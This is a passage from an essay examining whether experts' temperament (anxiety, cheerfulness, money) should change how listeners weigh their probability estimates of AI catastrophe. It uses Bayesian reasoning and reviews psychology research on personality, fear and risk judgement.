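Subtracting a fixed number of percentage points from every estimate doesn't work. Taking 11 points off 40% gives 29%, but taking 11 points off 5% gives a negative probability. Adjusting the log-odds avoids this problem. The log-odds of an event are the natural logarithm of the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. They are 0 for an estimate of 50%, negative for lower estimates and positive for higher ones. Multiplying the odds by a likelihood ratio adds the logarithm of that ratio to the log-odds, so a constant bias on this scale has the same effect as updating on a piece of evidence that doesn't exist.

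Suppose that anxiety adds 0.5, another invented number, to an expert's log-odds. If her estimate is 40%, her log-odds are −0.41, and subtracting 0.5 gives −0.91, or about 29%. The same correction would lower an estimate of 90% to about 85%, and one of 99% only to about 98.4%.

These corrections are small compared with the disagreement about AI. Bringing 40% down to 1% requires subtracting about 4.2 from the log odds, which would mean that anxiety had multiplied the odds by 66. Suppose instead that two people have evidence supporting 20%. If anxiety adds 0.5 for one and cheerfulness subtracts 0.5 for the other, they will say 29% and 13%. That difference is noticeable, but much smaller than the gap between Yampolskiy and LeCun. Explaining that gap by temperament would require an effect much larger than 0.5, and whether temperament has such an effect is an empirical question.

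A mild figure from an anxious expert can be reassuring. If she says 12%, subtracting the 0.5 from her log-odds gives 7.6%, so a listener who started at 10% might reasonably lower their estimate slightly. This doesn't contradict the earlier example about alarms, because an estimate of 12% from her is hardly alarming.

The correction also assumes that her anxiety adds the same amount to every estimate. If it instead makes her give slightly too much weight to each piece of frightening evidence, the error will grow with the number of pieces she has read. And if she already corrects for her anxiety, a listener who corrects for it again will end up with an estimate that is too low.

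### When the listener can check the argument

So far the listener has known only the expert's conclusion. If he also knows her argument, her temperament may stop mattering. The best-known explanation of why is Yudkowsky's essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007).

It begins with a famous geologist, Barry, and a teenage delinquent, Charles, who each make a surprising claim about rocks without giving reasons. A listener, Arthur, sensibly thinks Barry is probably right and Charles probably wrong. If both then give full technical arguments of equal quality, and Arthur understands them and checks the references, Barry has at best a small advantage. Now suppose one person gives a good argument and another a bad one, and each says theirs is the best anyone could give. Learning that both are physicists, or both clowns, should hardly change how much Arthur believes either claim. So a listener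 who knows a speaker's authority still has reason to hear the argument, but once he fully knows the argument, the authority adds little.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night. When it is running, there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. If you know only that it is night, the chance is 9%. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, whether or not you also know that it is night. Night makes the pavement slippery only through the sprinkler. The sprinkler therefore screens off the night, meaning that once you know whether it is on, the time of day adds no information about the pavement.

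In the same way, the truth of a claim tends to produce good arguments for it, and good arguments tend to convince experts. The expert's belief is evidence of the truth only by way of the arguments. In symbols:

P(truth | argument, expert's belief) = P(truth | argument).

Temperament is a second cause of the expert's belief, alongside her evidence. Another of Yudkowsky's examples, which uses two dice, shows how this works. If I roll a 6 with the first die, you learn nothing about the second. But if you also know that the two add up to 7, you can work out that the second is a 1. An expert's estimate is a bit like the total, with her evidence as one die and her temperament as the other. We learn nothing about AI from her temperament alone. Once we know her estimate, her temperament helps us guess how strong her evidence was, though we don't need to guess if we can see the evidence ourselves.

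For example, suppose a listener reads the anxious expert's paper, understands all of it, and decides that its evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3. His probability should rise from 10% to 25%, and it should stay there whether he then learns that the author is anxious or that she is calm. If he raised it further because a calm expert believes the conclusion, he would be counting the same evidence twice.

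### What the listener can't check

Yudkowsky says that we can never completely stop relying on authority. A listener who can't follow a technical argument hears only "impressive noises", and whether he believes them depends on who is making them. Even one who can follow it may not know about the evidence on the other side, which a good authority is more likely to have considered. Yudkowsky gives slightly more credence to a statement about Bayesian probability from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than to the same statement from himself, because Jaynes had fifty more years of experience. But when he found a small mistake in one of Jaynes's books, he trusted the algebra over Jaynes's experience.

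The first comment on the essay says that full technical arguments, given to people who can understand them, exist only in a few areas, and that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. If so, a researcher's paper lets readers ignore her temperament only for the part of her estimate that the paper supports. In another comment, Yudkowsky makes an exception for global warming. He says there are so many relevant observations that someone who tries to check the evidence himself will do even worse than someone who tries to choose the right authority. AI risk has fewer measurements, but a newcomer faces a similar problem because there are so many arguments.

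Listeners also overrate their ability to assess arguments. PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* describes an experiment in which participants could tell good arguments from bad ones, but their agreement with an argument affected their ratings about three times as much as its quality did. A listener who says he has examined a doomer's argument and found it weak may mostly be reporting that he disagrees with it.

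The author's temperament can also affect the numbers she estimates by judgement, and small differences compound. In the four-step argument from earlier, 80% for each step gives a 41% chance of catastrophe, but 70% gives 24%. Nothing in the argument shows which number is right. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about steps that rest on an intuition the listener couldn't reproduce without the same thirty years of experience. The listener can use his own numbers, but then his temperament may affect the result.

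An author can also mislead by choosing which true evidence to present, so what the evidence supports depends on how she chose it. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, an essay on LessWrong, illustrates this with a coin that is equally likely to be biased towards heads or tails, and lands on the favoured side two-thirds of the time. Somebody flips it ten times and truthfully tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If she had decided to report those three flips before seeing how they landed, each head doubles the odds that the coin favours heads. The odds are then 8 to 1, a probability of about 0.89. But if she reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails. The odds are then 1 to 16, a probability of about 0.06.

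An anxious researcher might select evidence like this without meaning to, because frightening results catch her attention. Her temperament is evidence about what she has left out, which checking the evidence she included won't reveal. A reader who knows how she selects can correct for it, so the essay recommends making any selection obvious. A reader who doesn't know should read her critics. Reading critics works less well if many honest people select the same way for the same reason, as a community of worried people or a company full of enthusiasts might.

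### Do people discount in this way?

Psychologists have tested whether people treat personal attacks roughly as Bayes' theorem recommends. They have mostly studied attacks on someone's character, knowledge or motives, and the results may not apply to remarks about someone's anxiety.

Harris, Hsu and Madsen studied an extreme case in *Because Hitler Did It!* (2012), which Hahn, Harris and Oaksford describe in *Rational argument, rational inference* (2012). Participants in the first experiment read five short dialogues. In four, one person said a policy on transport, economics, religion or banning smoking in parks was a bad idea because Hitler had introduced the same one. In the fifth, the speaker said a film was unsuitable for children because it had been one of Hitler's favourites. Participants rated how convinced the other person should be that the policy was good or the film suitable.

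Participants then estimated, for each topic, what proportion of bad policies and what proportion of good policies Hitler had been responsible for. The researchers used the ratio of these two figures, the likelihood ratio, to calculate how convincing each argument should be. Their predictions accounted for 92% of the variation in the average ratings across the five topics, without any numbers being adjusted to fit. So participants seemed to treat "Hitler did it" as stronger evidence on topics where they thought it distinguished bad policies from good ones. But the 92% figure is for group averages over only five topics, so it is weak evidence of how well any one person reasoned.

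Oaksford and Hahn tested more ordinary attacks on 32 psychology students. In one dialogue, A has heard someone say that Fords drive better and thinks it may be true. B replies that this person "doesn't know the first thing about cars". In other dialogues, the attack was that a company belonged to the father-in-law of the person recommending it, or that a critic's own statistics were no better than those they criticized. On average, participants put A's belief at 50% before the attack and 37% after.

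A Bayesian model in which the attack reduced the source's reliability from 99% to 50% accounted for 96% of the variation. But the researchers chose four starting beliefs by hand to fit eight averages, so the 96% overstates the support for the model. According to the model, belief after the attack stayed above where it had been before anyone praised the car, as it should, but participants never stated that earlier belief. B also flatly asserts that Fords don't drive better, which may explain some of the fall in belief.

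An older theory of argument holds that a personal attack can break the rules of a discussion, and that people should ignore it when it does. Bhatia and Oaksford (2015), in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem*, adapted an experiment in which other researchers had asked how reasonable such attacks were, and measured how far the attacks changed people's beliefs. The older theory could not explain the results, which Bhatia and Oaksford modelled in Bayesian terms. People were very sensitive to whether the attack was relevant to the claim. Bhatia and Oaksford infer that jurors probably can't ignore evidence of a witness's bad character when a judge tells them to, but did not test this in a courtroom.

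People's estimates do sometimes fall below their starting point. In the summer of 2015, Madsen (2016), in *Trump supported it?!*, asked 252 Americans about an unnamed policy. A speaker said she had no idea whether the policy was good, which put the starting probability that it was good at 50%. Participants then learnt that a presidential candidate supported or opposed it. Support from Bernie Sanders raised their average estimate to 65%. Support from Donald Trump lowered it to 31%, and his opposition raised it to 64%. Most participants were Democrats, and they rated Trump's trustworthiness at 18 out of 100 on average.

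Someone who thinks a political candidate wants the wrong things may reasonably treat his support for a policy as a sign that the policy is bad. It would be a mistake to treat an anxious researcher's warning as a sign of safety, because she isn't aiming at false alarms. Madsen's model, which used participants' own ratings of each candidate's trustworthiness and expertise, accounted for 82% of the variation in the averages, but for individuals it accounted for only 46% when the candidate supported the policy and 32% when he opposed it.

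All these experiments compare people's conclusions with assumptions that the people stated or the researchers inferred, but none checks whether those assumptions are true. Someone might put the chance of danger at 10% and wrongly believe that anxious experts sound the alarm 90% of the time when there is danger and 85% of the time when there isn't. An alarm from an anxious expert would then hardly change his estimate. He would be reasoning correctly from a false belief about anxious experts.

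### Past false alarms

An expert's record shows more directly how often she raises false alarms. Suppose the listener thinks she is equally likely to be like the even-tempered expert or the anxious one. He finds five past dangers that turned out to be harmless and learns that she raised the alarm about four of them. This is about 40 times as probable if she is like the anxious expert as it is if she is like the even-tempered one. He can then be almost certain, without knowing anything about her childhood, that he should give her next alarm a ratio of about 1.5.

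A person's record of false alarms has to include the times she stayed calm. Four false alarms out of five apparent dangers that proved harmless is a bad record, but four out of two hundred is a very good one, and critics tend to remember only the four. Some apparent false alarms may also have been warnings that worked. If an engineer warns that a dam will burst and the owners reinforce it in time, the dam's survival doesn't count against her.

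Old opinions about AI are especially hard to score. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers how far others should rely on Yudkowsky's estimates, partly by looking at his past views. One of these views concerns fast take-off, the idea that AI will go very quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The post's author later clarified that he thought great confidence in this idea was unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s, because the arguments for it had significant gaps. This criticism of Yudkowsky's reasoning could be right even if a fast take-off happens. After commenters suggested a more favourable reading of another example, the author said he would qualify it or leave it out.

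Warnings of human extinction raise a further problem, because people can look back only on warnings that failed. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that extinction warnings are always wrong and a 50% chance that they are right one time in five. He should give a new warning a 10% chance of being right. He then learns that there were five earlier warnings and all of them failed, which was certain to happen if warnings are always wrong. If each had a one-in-five chance of being right, humanity had only about a 33% chance of surviving all five, but anyone who did survive would also have seen five failures.

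Philosophers disagree about what he should conclude. Some think he learns nothing from his survival, because he could not have observed anything else, so he should stay at 10%. Others think his survival is evidence like any other. It was about three times as probable if the warnings were always wrong, so on this view he should lower his estimate to about 5%. Even then, five failures only halve the probability, and nobody should treat a 5% chance of extinction as a false alarm.

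The problem doesn't affect warnings of disasters that would leave witnesses. If someone predicted famines that would kill hundreds of millions of people, billions of others would have survived to see them, so the failure of that prediction is ordinary evidence about his judgement. This applies to overpopulation, which is on Landau-Taylor's list of failed apocalypses. Nuclear winter is also on the list, but its absence isn't evidence about the judgement of the scientists who warned of it, because they were describing what would follow a nuclear war, and there hasn't been one.

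The same problem gives optimists an unearned advantage. People who predicted that humanity would survive have been right every time anyone could check, but they would have the same record if humanity had merely been lucky.

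## What is known about temperament and AI risk estimates

Before discounting an anxious person's estimate of the risk from AI, we need to know whether anxiety raises such estimates, and by how much. A critic who blames doomers' anxiety has to establish five things:

1. Anxious people give higher estimates than calm people do.
2. The difference is large enough to matter.
3. It exists among experts as well as the public.
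4. The anxiety causes the high estimates, and not the other way round.
5. Anxiety makes people judge the risk less accurately.

A critic who says optimists are cheerful by nature, or paid to be optimistic, must show the same things about cheerfulness or money. Psychologists have studied the public's attitudes to AI in some detail but have hardly studied experts' temperaments.

### Personality and the public

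Many psychologists describe personality using the "Big Five" traits: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Neuroticism, a tendency to feel tense, low and easily upset, is the closest of these to what people mean by an anxious disposition. Squaring the correlation between a trait and an attitude gives the share of variance, which is how much of the difference between people's attitudes the trait statistically accounts for. A correlation of 0.2 means a share of 4%.

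Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes towards AI*, gave 298 American adults a personality questionnaire and twelve questions about AI. They predicted that neurotic people would view AI less favourably, but the correlation was only −0.07, which explains about 0.5% of the variance and was not statistically significant. Given the sample size, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.18 and 0.04, so neuroticism probably explains at most 3% of the variance. All five personality traits together explained 8% of the variance beyond what age and gender explained.

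*GAAIS-J* tested a Japanese version of a widely used questionnaire on a large sample, and *The relationship between medical students’ attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality* covered 253 students in China. To compare the two studies, the table gives each trait's correlation with favourable attitudes toward AI, with the share of variance it explains in brackets.

| Trait | American adults | Japanese sample | Chinese medical students |
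| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuroticism | −0.07 (0.5%) | −0.17 (3%) | −0.04 (0.1%) |
| Agreeableness | 0.22 (5%) | 0.21 (4%) | 0.19 (4%) |
| Openness | 0.14 (2%) | 0.30 (9%) | 0.37 (14%) |
| Conscientiousness | 0.08 (0.6%) | 0.30 (9%) | −0.21 (4%) |
| Extraversion | 0.04 (0.2%) | 0.09 (0.8%) | −0.03 (0.1%) |

Neuroticism correlates in the expected direction each time, but only weakly. Agreeableness has a stronger correlation, which is nearly the same in all three samples. Stein and colleagues suggest that agreeable people are more trusting, including of the companies behind AI. They also found that people inclined to believe in conspiracies viewed AI less favourably (a correlation of −0.22, or about 5% of the variance). So if personality affects how people see AI, trust may matter more than anxiety.

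The Japanese and Chinese studies also measured negative attitudes separately, and their results seem to conflict. Neurotic people in Japan had slightly more negative attitudes (0.14, or 2%), while neurotic students in China scored lower on the negative scale (−0.26, or 7%). Researchers often reverse the scores on negative questions, so that a high score means a more forgiving view. If the Chinese study did this, its neurotic students had more negative attitudes too. Reversed scoring would also explain why agreeable and open students scored higher on both the positive and negative scales.

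Short questionnaires measure traits imprecisely, which makes correlations look smaller than they are. Correcting for this might raise a correlation of 0.20 to 0.25, which would still account for only about 6% of the variance.

A bigger problem is that these questionnaires measure whether people like AI, not how dangerous they think it is. Someone can use a chatbot happily all day and still put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. *P(doom) versus AI optimism* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) came closer to measuring perceived danger. Its survey, as described in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026), covered 402 Americans in June 2023, some of whom had just spent at least ten minutes talking to a chatbot. Most people disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Neurotic and lonely people tended to have less favourable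 views of AI's effects on society, while agreeable and sociable people had more favourable ones. That gives the critics of doomers some support, but whether people worry about a takeover doesn't show how likely they think it is. A calm person who thought a takeover 30% likely might still say he doesn't worry about it.

In one study, 325 people judged how plausible and how likely it was that an AI would deceive humans, in scenarios taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The "Dark Triad" traits of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) were associated with how people judged the risk from advanced AI, but only among those who said they knew something about machine learning. Manipulative people may find it easier to imagine a manipulative machine, though this is speculation. Critics usually mention a different trait.

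Some evidence also suggests that people differ in how much they worry about AI in general. Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?* describes a survey from October 2025 in which 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 possible harms, from deepfakes to autonomous weapons. People who worried about one harm tended to worry about the others, with an average correlation of 0.48 between any two. Clearer Thinking, the website that ran the survey, found that a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. We would see this pattern if some people worry more about everything, if some just tick high numbers, or if people differ in how powerful they expect AI to become, since a more powerful technology could do more of all 16 harms. The survey didn't measure anxiety, so we can't tell which of these explanations is right. Age, gender, education, politics, income,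 religion and knowledge of AI together explained only 8% of the differences in overall concern.

There is also some related evidence on the charge that doomers are drawn to apocalypse. In UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, the psychologist Matthew Billet reports that belief in the end of the world is surprisingly common in the United States and influences how people interpret global threats. This finding is about Americans in general rather than doomers specifically, and it concerns a belief more than a temperament.

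### Personality and the experts

No published study seems to have measured AI experts' anxiety or optimism and compared it with their catastrophe estimates. This is the most important gap in the research because people argue about experts' estimates. A link among the public might not hold for experts, who have spent years on the arguments. It could also be stronger among experts if they all know the same evidence and differ mainly in temperament.

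The closest evidence is a 2024 survey that asked about 125 researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, about their personalities and their opinions on the field. On average they were more neurotic than the general population, and a simple statistical model predicted their opinions from their personality scores better than chance. This suggests temperament and professional opinions are related in some way. But the best predictor of support for pausing or slowing AI development was how much a researcher valued liberty, not how anxious they were.

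The finding about neuroticism is shaky. The researchers' "general population" appears to have been a sample from Brazil. In an earlier, larger survey from 2018, about 1,500 members of the effective altruism movement, which supplies many of the people who work on AI risk, rated themselves on descriptions such as "anxious, easily upset". Men in the movement were less neurotic than other men of their age, by nearly 0.4 of a standard deviation among those in their twenties and thirties. Neuroticism was not reliably linked to how highly members ranked AI and other long-term risks against causes such as global poverty. Members who ranked the long-term risks higher were slightly less inclined to imagine other people's points of view.

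In the alignment survey, leaders of alignment organisations described themselves as very optimistic by temperament, saying for instance that they tend to see the glass as half full. Yet most researchers in the survey supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI, and most thought the field was not on track to solve alignment in time. If the leaders shared these views, they fit neither stereotype, because their optimism didn't stop them from taking the danger seriously. It may have helped them start organisations to address it.

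### Does fear cause the belief?

Emotions correlate much more strongly with beliefs about AI than personality traits do. Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, asked 159 Americans about the singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and begins to improve itself. Fear of the singularity correlated at 0.51 with expecting bad consequences from it, so the two share 26% of their variance.

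The fear measured here is fear of AI, not a general tendency to be afraid, and people who think something is dangerous can be expected to fear it, so this finding does not prove that fear drives pessimism. Some of the questions about fear were also partly about beliefs. One asked people whether they were concerned that AI would become uncontrollable, and someone who thinks that can't happen is unlikely to say yes.

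Coelho and colleagues built a statistical model in which fear and other feelings shape what people expect from the singularity, and these expectations shape their attitude to AI. The model fitted the data well, but everyone answered all the questions at one time, and a model with the causal directions reversed might fit just as well. Fearful people had less favourable attitudes overall but, oddly, more fear went with more favourable attitudes once the model held their other feelings constant. This can happen when two predictors overlap heavily, and it is a reason not to infer much about causes from the model.

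Beliefs about AI can probably cause fear. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a review for psychiatrists, describes how a perceived threat to people's jobs, values or control over their lives can trigger a deep existential anxiety. Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* reports on an experiment in which researchers showed more than 10,000 people different accounts of AI, and accounts of future catastrophe made people more concerned. A doomer's anxiety may therefore come from what she has read.

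Reverse causation is less of a problem for lasting traits. If a woman was anxious at school, years before she heard of AI risk, worrying about AI can't have made her so. But people answer personality questionnaires by describing themselves as they are now, and someone who has spent five years expecting a catastrophe may well describe herself as easily upset. To tell which came first, researchers would need to measure people's temperament before they encounter the arguments about AI risk and ask for their estimates later.

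Experiments on mood offer better evidence that feelings can change risk estimates. In *Affect, Generalization, and the Perception of Risk*, Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky (1983) had people read a short newspaper-style report of a tragic event and then estimate how often various misfortunes happen. The report raised their estimates across the board, whether or not the risk resembled the event. A story about a fatal stabbing, for example, raised estimates of natural hazards as much as estimates of homicide. A story about a happy event lowered estimates by a comparable amount. The stories contained no information about floods or disease, so the change must have come from the readers' mood.

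Later work showed that different negative emotions can affect risk estimates differently. *Fear, Anger, and Risk* (Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner, 2001) found that fearful people made pessimistic estimates, while angry people made optimistic ones, more like those of happy people. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Lerner and other colleagues repeated the test with a national sample of 973 Americans. Fear again raised estimates of risk and anger lowered them, whether the researchers induced the emotion or people already felt it. Kokotajlo said that he felt fear, sadness and anger about his own forecast. His fear and anger might therefore have pushed his estimates in opposite directions.

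In *The Influence of Fear on Risk Taking*, Wake, Wormwood and Satpute (2020) combined 68 samples totaling over 9,500 people and found an average correlation of 0.22 between fear or anxiety and either avoiding risks or judging them to be higher. A correlation of that size accounts for about 5% of the variance, and the results varied a lot between studies. The average combines experiments with studies that only measured how anxious people were.

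This evidence is causal, and it is the strongest part of the case against trusting frightened people's estimates. But it concerns moods that last for minutes and quick guesses about familiar dangers. A researcher who has revised an estimate over several years, on good days and bad ones, has had many chances to correct for a passing mood, though fewer to correct for a permanent one.

### What divides the experts

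If temperament explained most of the disagreement about AI, researchers should have trouble finding another factor that explains most of it. Their results are mixed.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent forecasting records, spent four months debating threats to humanity. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither group changed the other's views much, even though the organisers rewarded participants for sharing their best arguments.

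In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had organised the tournament, ran a smaller and more intensive follow-up with 11 experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. They read, argued and made forecasts for eight weeks, and the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this while the typical concerned participant spent 31. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of those who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians were now giving AI more attention, not because of anything the sceptics had said.

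Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement. Different expectations about the next few years don't explain much of it either. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and change people's minds, and one of the best they found would close only about 5% of the distance between the groups. They disagreed about the longer term: when AI would far surpass humans, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everybody, and how well society would respond.

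These disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics distrusted as a way of forecasting.

One result is hard to explain by a general tendency to fear the worst. When asked whether AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or in human well-being, the concerned group gave a median of 40% and the sceptics gave 30%. The concerned group's odds were about 1.6 times the sceptics' on this question, compared with about 200 times for a catastrophe by 2100. If anxiety multiplied a person's odds by the same amount whatever the question, the two ratios should have been the same. Temperament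 could still have a subtler effect, for example by making rapid change seem more or less believable. The sceptics were not especially relaxed either, since some of them described a 1% risk as high.

The project didn't measure anyone's personality, and its organisers say they can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from arguments, how much from worldviews that are hard to put into words, and how much from motives unrelated to the truth. They noticed that both groups thought it would be very informative to learn whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. That could be deference to friends, or a sensible belief that well-informed people would change their minds only for good reasons. None of this can be precise, because the project had 22 participants, many of them suggested by the organisers' own contacts.

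Field's survey found a similar division among AI experts. *The Economics of p(doom)* sums it up as two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and one that sees it as an agent they can't. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* asked experts how well they knew various safety concepts and how far they agreed with statements such as the claim that human-level AI is too distant to worry about. Again, the direction of causation is unclear, since experts may be unconcerned because they haven't read about the risks, or may not have read about them because they were never concerned. Still, these studies have identified specific beliefs that separate the two sides, and nobody has yet identified a specific trait that does.

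### Cheerfulness and money

There is less evidence about optimists' temperaments. In a comparison of many countries, *Conditional Values* (2026) found that the best predictor of a favourable view of AI was a general belief that science and technology are beneficial. Yet removing that belief from the statistical model made it only slightly worse: given one person with a favourable view and one without, its chance of telling them apart fell by about two percentage points. The belief is also not, or not only, a matter of temperament, since someone may hold it because vaccines work.

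People who say that optimists are in denial can cite a large literature on "unrealistic optimism". In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked students to compare their chances of experiencing various events with their classmates' chances. On average, they thought themselves less likely than others to get divorced or have a heart attack, and more likely to own a home. Not everyone can be better off than average, so many psychologists concluded that most people are biased towards optimism.

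In *Unrealistic Optimism About Future Life Events*, Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn (2011) argued that much of this evidence is a statistical artefact. Suppose 10 people in 100 will get a disease, and a perfect test has told everyone whether they will. Asked to compare their risk with the average on a scale from −3 to +3, the 90 healthy people might correctly answer −1, because their risk is a little below the average of 10%. The other 10 would answer +3, the top of the scale. The group's average is −0.6, which looks like optimism even though nobody has made a mistake. Most of the bad events in these studies are rare, so most people really are at below-average risk.

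If Harris and Hahn are right, the same method should make people look pessimistic about rare good events, and other researchers have found that it often does. Ordinary optimism wouldn't produce that pattern. People may still be unrealistically optimistic, since the criticism shows only that the usual comparison can't establish it. Psychologists have since defended the claim that people are unrealistically optimistic with other methods, and have argued about those methods too.

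Even a well-established bias of this kind might not apply to AI. It concerns people who think they will be luckier than their neighbours, and no one expects to survive human extinction while their neighbours don't. An optimist about AI thinks that everyone will be fine. Showing that this view is too cheerful would require evidence that cheerful people underestimate disasters that affect everybody. The happy story in Johnson and Tversky's experiment provides only initial evidence of this.

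Data on money are even scarcer. Apart from the marginal difference Truong and colleagues found between executives and academics, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that, weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, its employee Evan Hubinger said publicly that the company still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. Some people called the statement a blunder, and others called it a calculated attempt to market the company through fear.

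Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI, has put the chance of extinction at 10–20%. One person's case proves nothing, and nobody seems to have done a proper study, though it would be possible. Researchers could ask the same people for anonymous estimates before and after they join an AI company, or compare employees who hold many shares with colleagues who hold few.

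### Are gloomy people better judges?

Some psychologists have thought that sad people see the world more accurately than happy people do. If this is true, a doomer could admit that she is gloomy and say that her gloom is why she is right.

The idea of "depressive realism" comes from experiments Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published in 1979. Students either pressed a button or didn't, then judged how much control they had over whether a light came on. Depressed students judged this fairly accurately, while the others sometimes thought they had control when they had none.

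Amelia Dev and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser?*, tried to replicate the effect with better measures and a plan registered in advance. They gave 246 online workers and 134 students a similar task and a test of overconfidence. People with more symptoms of depression were no less prone to the illusion of control, and no less overconfident. They also did no worse at these tasks, so the study gives neither doomers nor optimists a reason to think that gloom affects how well someone judges AI risk.

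Experiments on mood show that fear and happiness lead people to different estimates of risk, but not which estimates are more accurate. A little anxiety might improve accuracy if calm people normally underestimate rare disasters, but it would reduce accuracy if they already judge such disasters about right. Researchers could find out which is true for floods, epidemics or financial crises by comparing the records of anxious and calm forecasters.

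### How much of the premise stands

On the doomer side, neuroticism is fairly likely to be linked to disliking AI, but it accounts for perhaps 0–3% of the differences between people in how much they dislike it. A link between neuroticism and the probabilities people give for AI catastrophe is plausible but almost untested, and it is unknown whether one exists among experts. Passing fear raises people's estimates of ordinary risks. It has not been shown whether a lasting anxious disposition also raises considered estimates of AI risk, or whether it makes them less accurate.

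The psychological case against optimists is weaker on nearly every point than the case against pessimists, mostly because fewer people have studied it. Good moods temporarily lower estimates of risk, and people who are more trusting like AI slightly more. But the bias that critics cite most often may be partly an artefact, and the evidence on whether money affects estimates is anecdotal and conflicting.

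The most basic question is whether temperament correlates with AI risk estimates, and it would be easy to answer. When 1,321 AI researchers gave their estimates in 2023, ten more questions would have provided a rough measure of their personalities. A sample of that size would usually be enough to detect a correlation as small as 0.08, which would explain less than 1% of the variance in the estimates.

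## The symmetry argument: explaining the optimists too

A doomer who is called anxious can reply that her critic is merely cheerful. The symmetry argument makes the general claim that psychology can explain optimists' estimates as easily as doomers'. It needs only a plausible story about each group, and such stories are easy to find. Scott Alexander (2019), in *Caution On Bias Arguments*, uses the example of colonising the Moon. People in favour may have watched too much science fiction, or remember the first landing with patriotic pride. People against may dislike technology, or have an inborn preference for forests and grassland. Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes a popular blog, finds that he could accuse himself of bias in either direction. Living among technology enthusiasts in the San Francisco Bay Area could bias him in favour. But he is also a Democrat, which could bias him against,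 because the loudest supporter of new Moon missions was Donald Trump.

People draw three conclusions from this symmetry. Some say that the accusations cancel out, so everyone should drop them. Others say that we should discount what both sides tell us and examine their arguments directly. Still others say that psychological explanation proves too much, because it would debunk every opinion. These conclusions conflict. Discounting both sides means accepting both accusations, whereas each estimate is as trustworthy as before if the accusations cancel out.

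### Do the accusations cancel out?

The two biases sometimes cancel out. In the earlier example of the invented experts, the listener starts at 10%, then hears an alarm from the anxious expert, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and a reassurance from the cheerful one, with a ratio of two-thirds. These multiply to 1, so he stays at 10%. Two even-tempered experts who disagreed would have had ratios of 4 and one quarter, which also multiply to 1. When there is one expert on each side and their biases mirror each other, the listener can ignore temperament.

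Now suppose that three experts independently warn him and one reassures him. If all four are even-tempered, he should move to 64%. If the three are anxious and the fourth is cheerful, he should move only to 20%. The biases are still equal and opposite, but a listener who ignored them would arrive at 64%, about three times too high.

The biases may also differ in strength. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance of AI doom, but anxiety adds 1 to one person's log-odds and cheerfulness subtracts 0.2 from another's. Their estimates will be 40% and 17%, and averaging their log-odds gives 27%, which is still too high.

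Distrusting both sides equally doesn't make the midpoint between their estimates correct, though people who distrust both often settle on a number in between. If one person puts the chance of doom at 40% and another at 1%, the midpoint is 20.5% if we average the percentages and 7.6% if we average the log-odds, and the two people's temperaments give us no reason to prefer either method. The midpoint also depends on whom we listen to. If Yampolskiy, at 99%, replaces the person at 40%, the ordinary midpoint rises to 50%, although nobody has learnt anything about AI. And if both people relied on the same misleading study, the best estimate may lie above or below both of theirs. Retreating to 50% is odder still, because someone who does so out of distrust for both a doomer at 40% and an optimist at 1% ends up more alarmed than the doomer.

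Replying "you're biased too" also fails to answer a sound accusation of bias. Suppose one witness to a road accident was drunk and the other was looking at his phone. The drunk witness may be right to point out the phone, but he was still drunk, and the court now has two poor witnesses instead of one. His reply would matter more if the only evidence that he was drunk were the other man's word.

The same is true of AI. Suppose an optimist can show that a doomer's estimate rose from 10% to 40% in the week after she saw a frightening film, with no new evidence in between. She can't defend the 40% estimate by mentioning his salary. But if he has only an impression that she is anxious, his salary is relevant, because it may have biased that impression.

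### Should we discount both sides?

It is more reasonable to discount both sides' testimony and look at their arguments. A reader who can follow an argument should do this anyway, because once he fully understands it, its author's temperament is no further evidence of whether it is sound. Since psychological explanations can be given for both sides, he has reason to check reassuring arguments as carefully as frightening ones.

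But discounting everyone's opinion equally would ignore information, because how much to discount an opinion depends on whether the person's temperament would lead them to express it.

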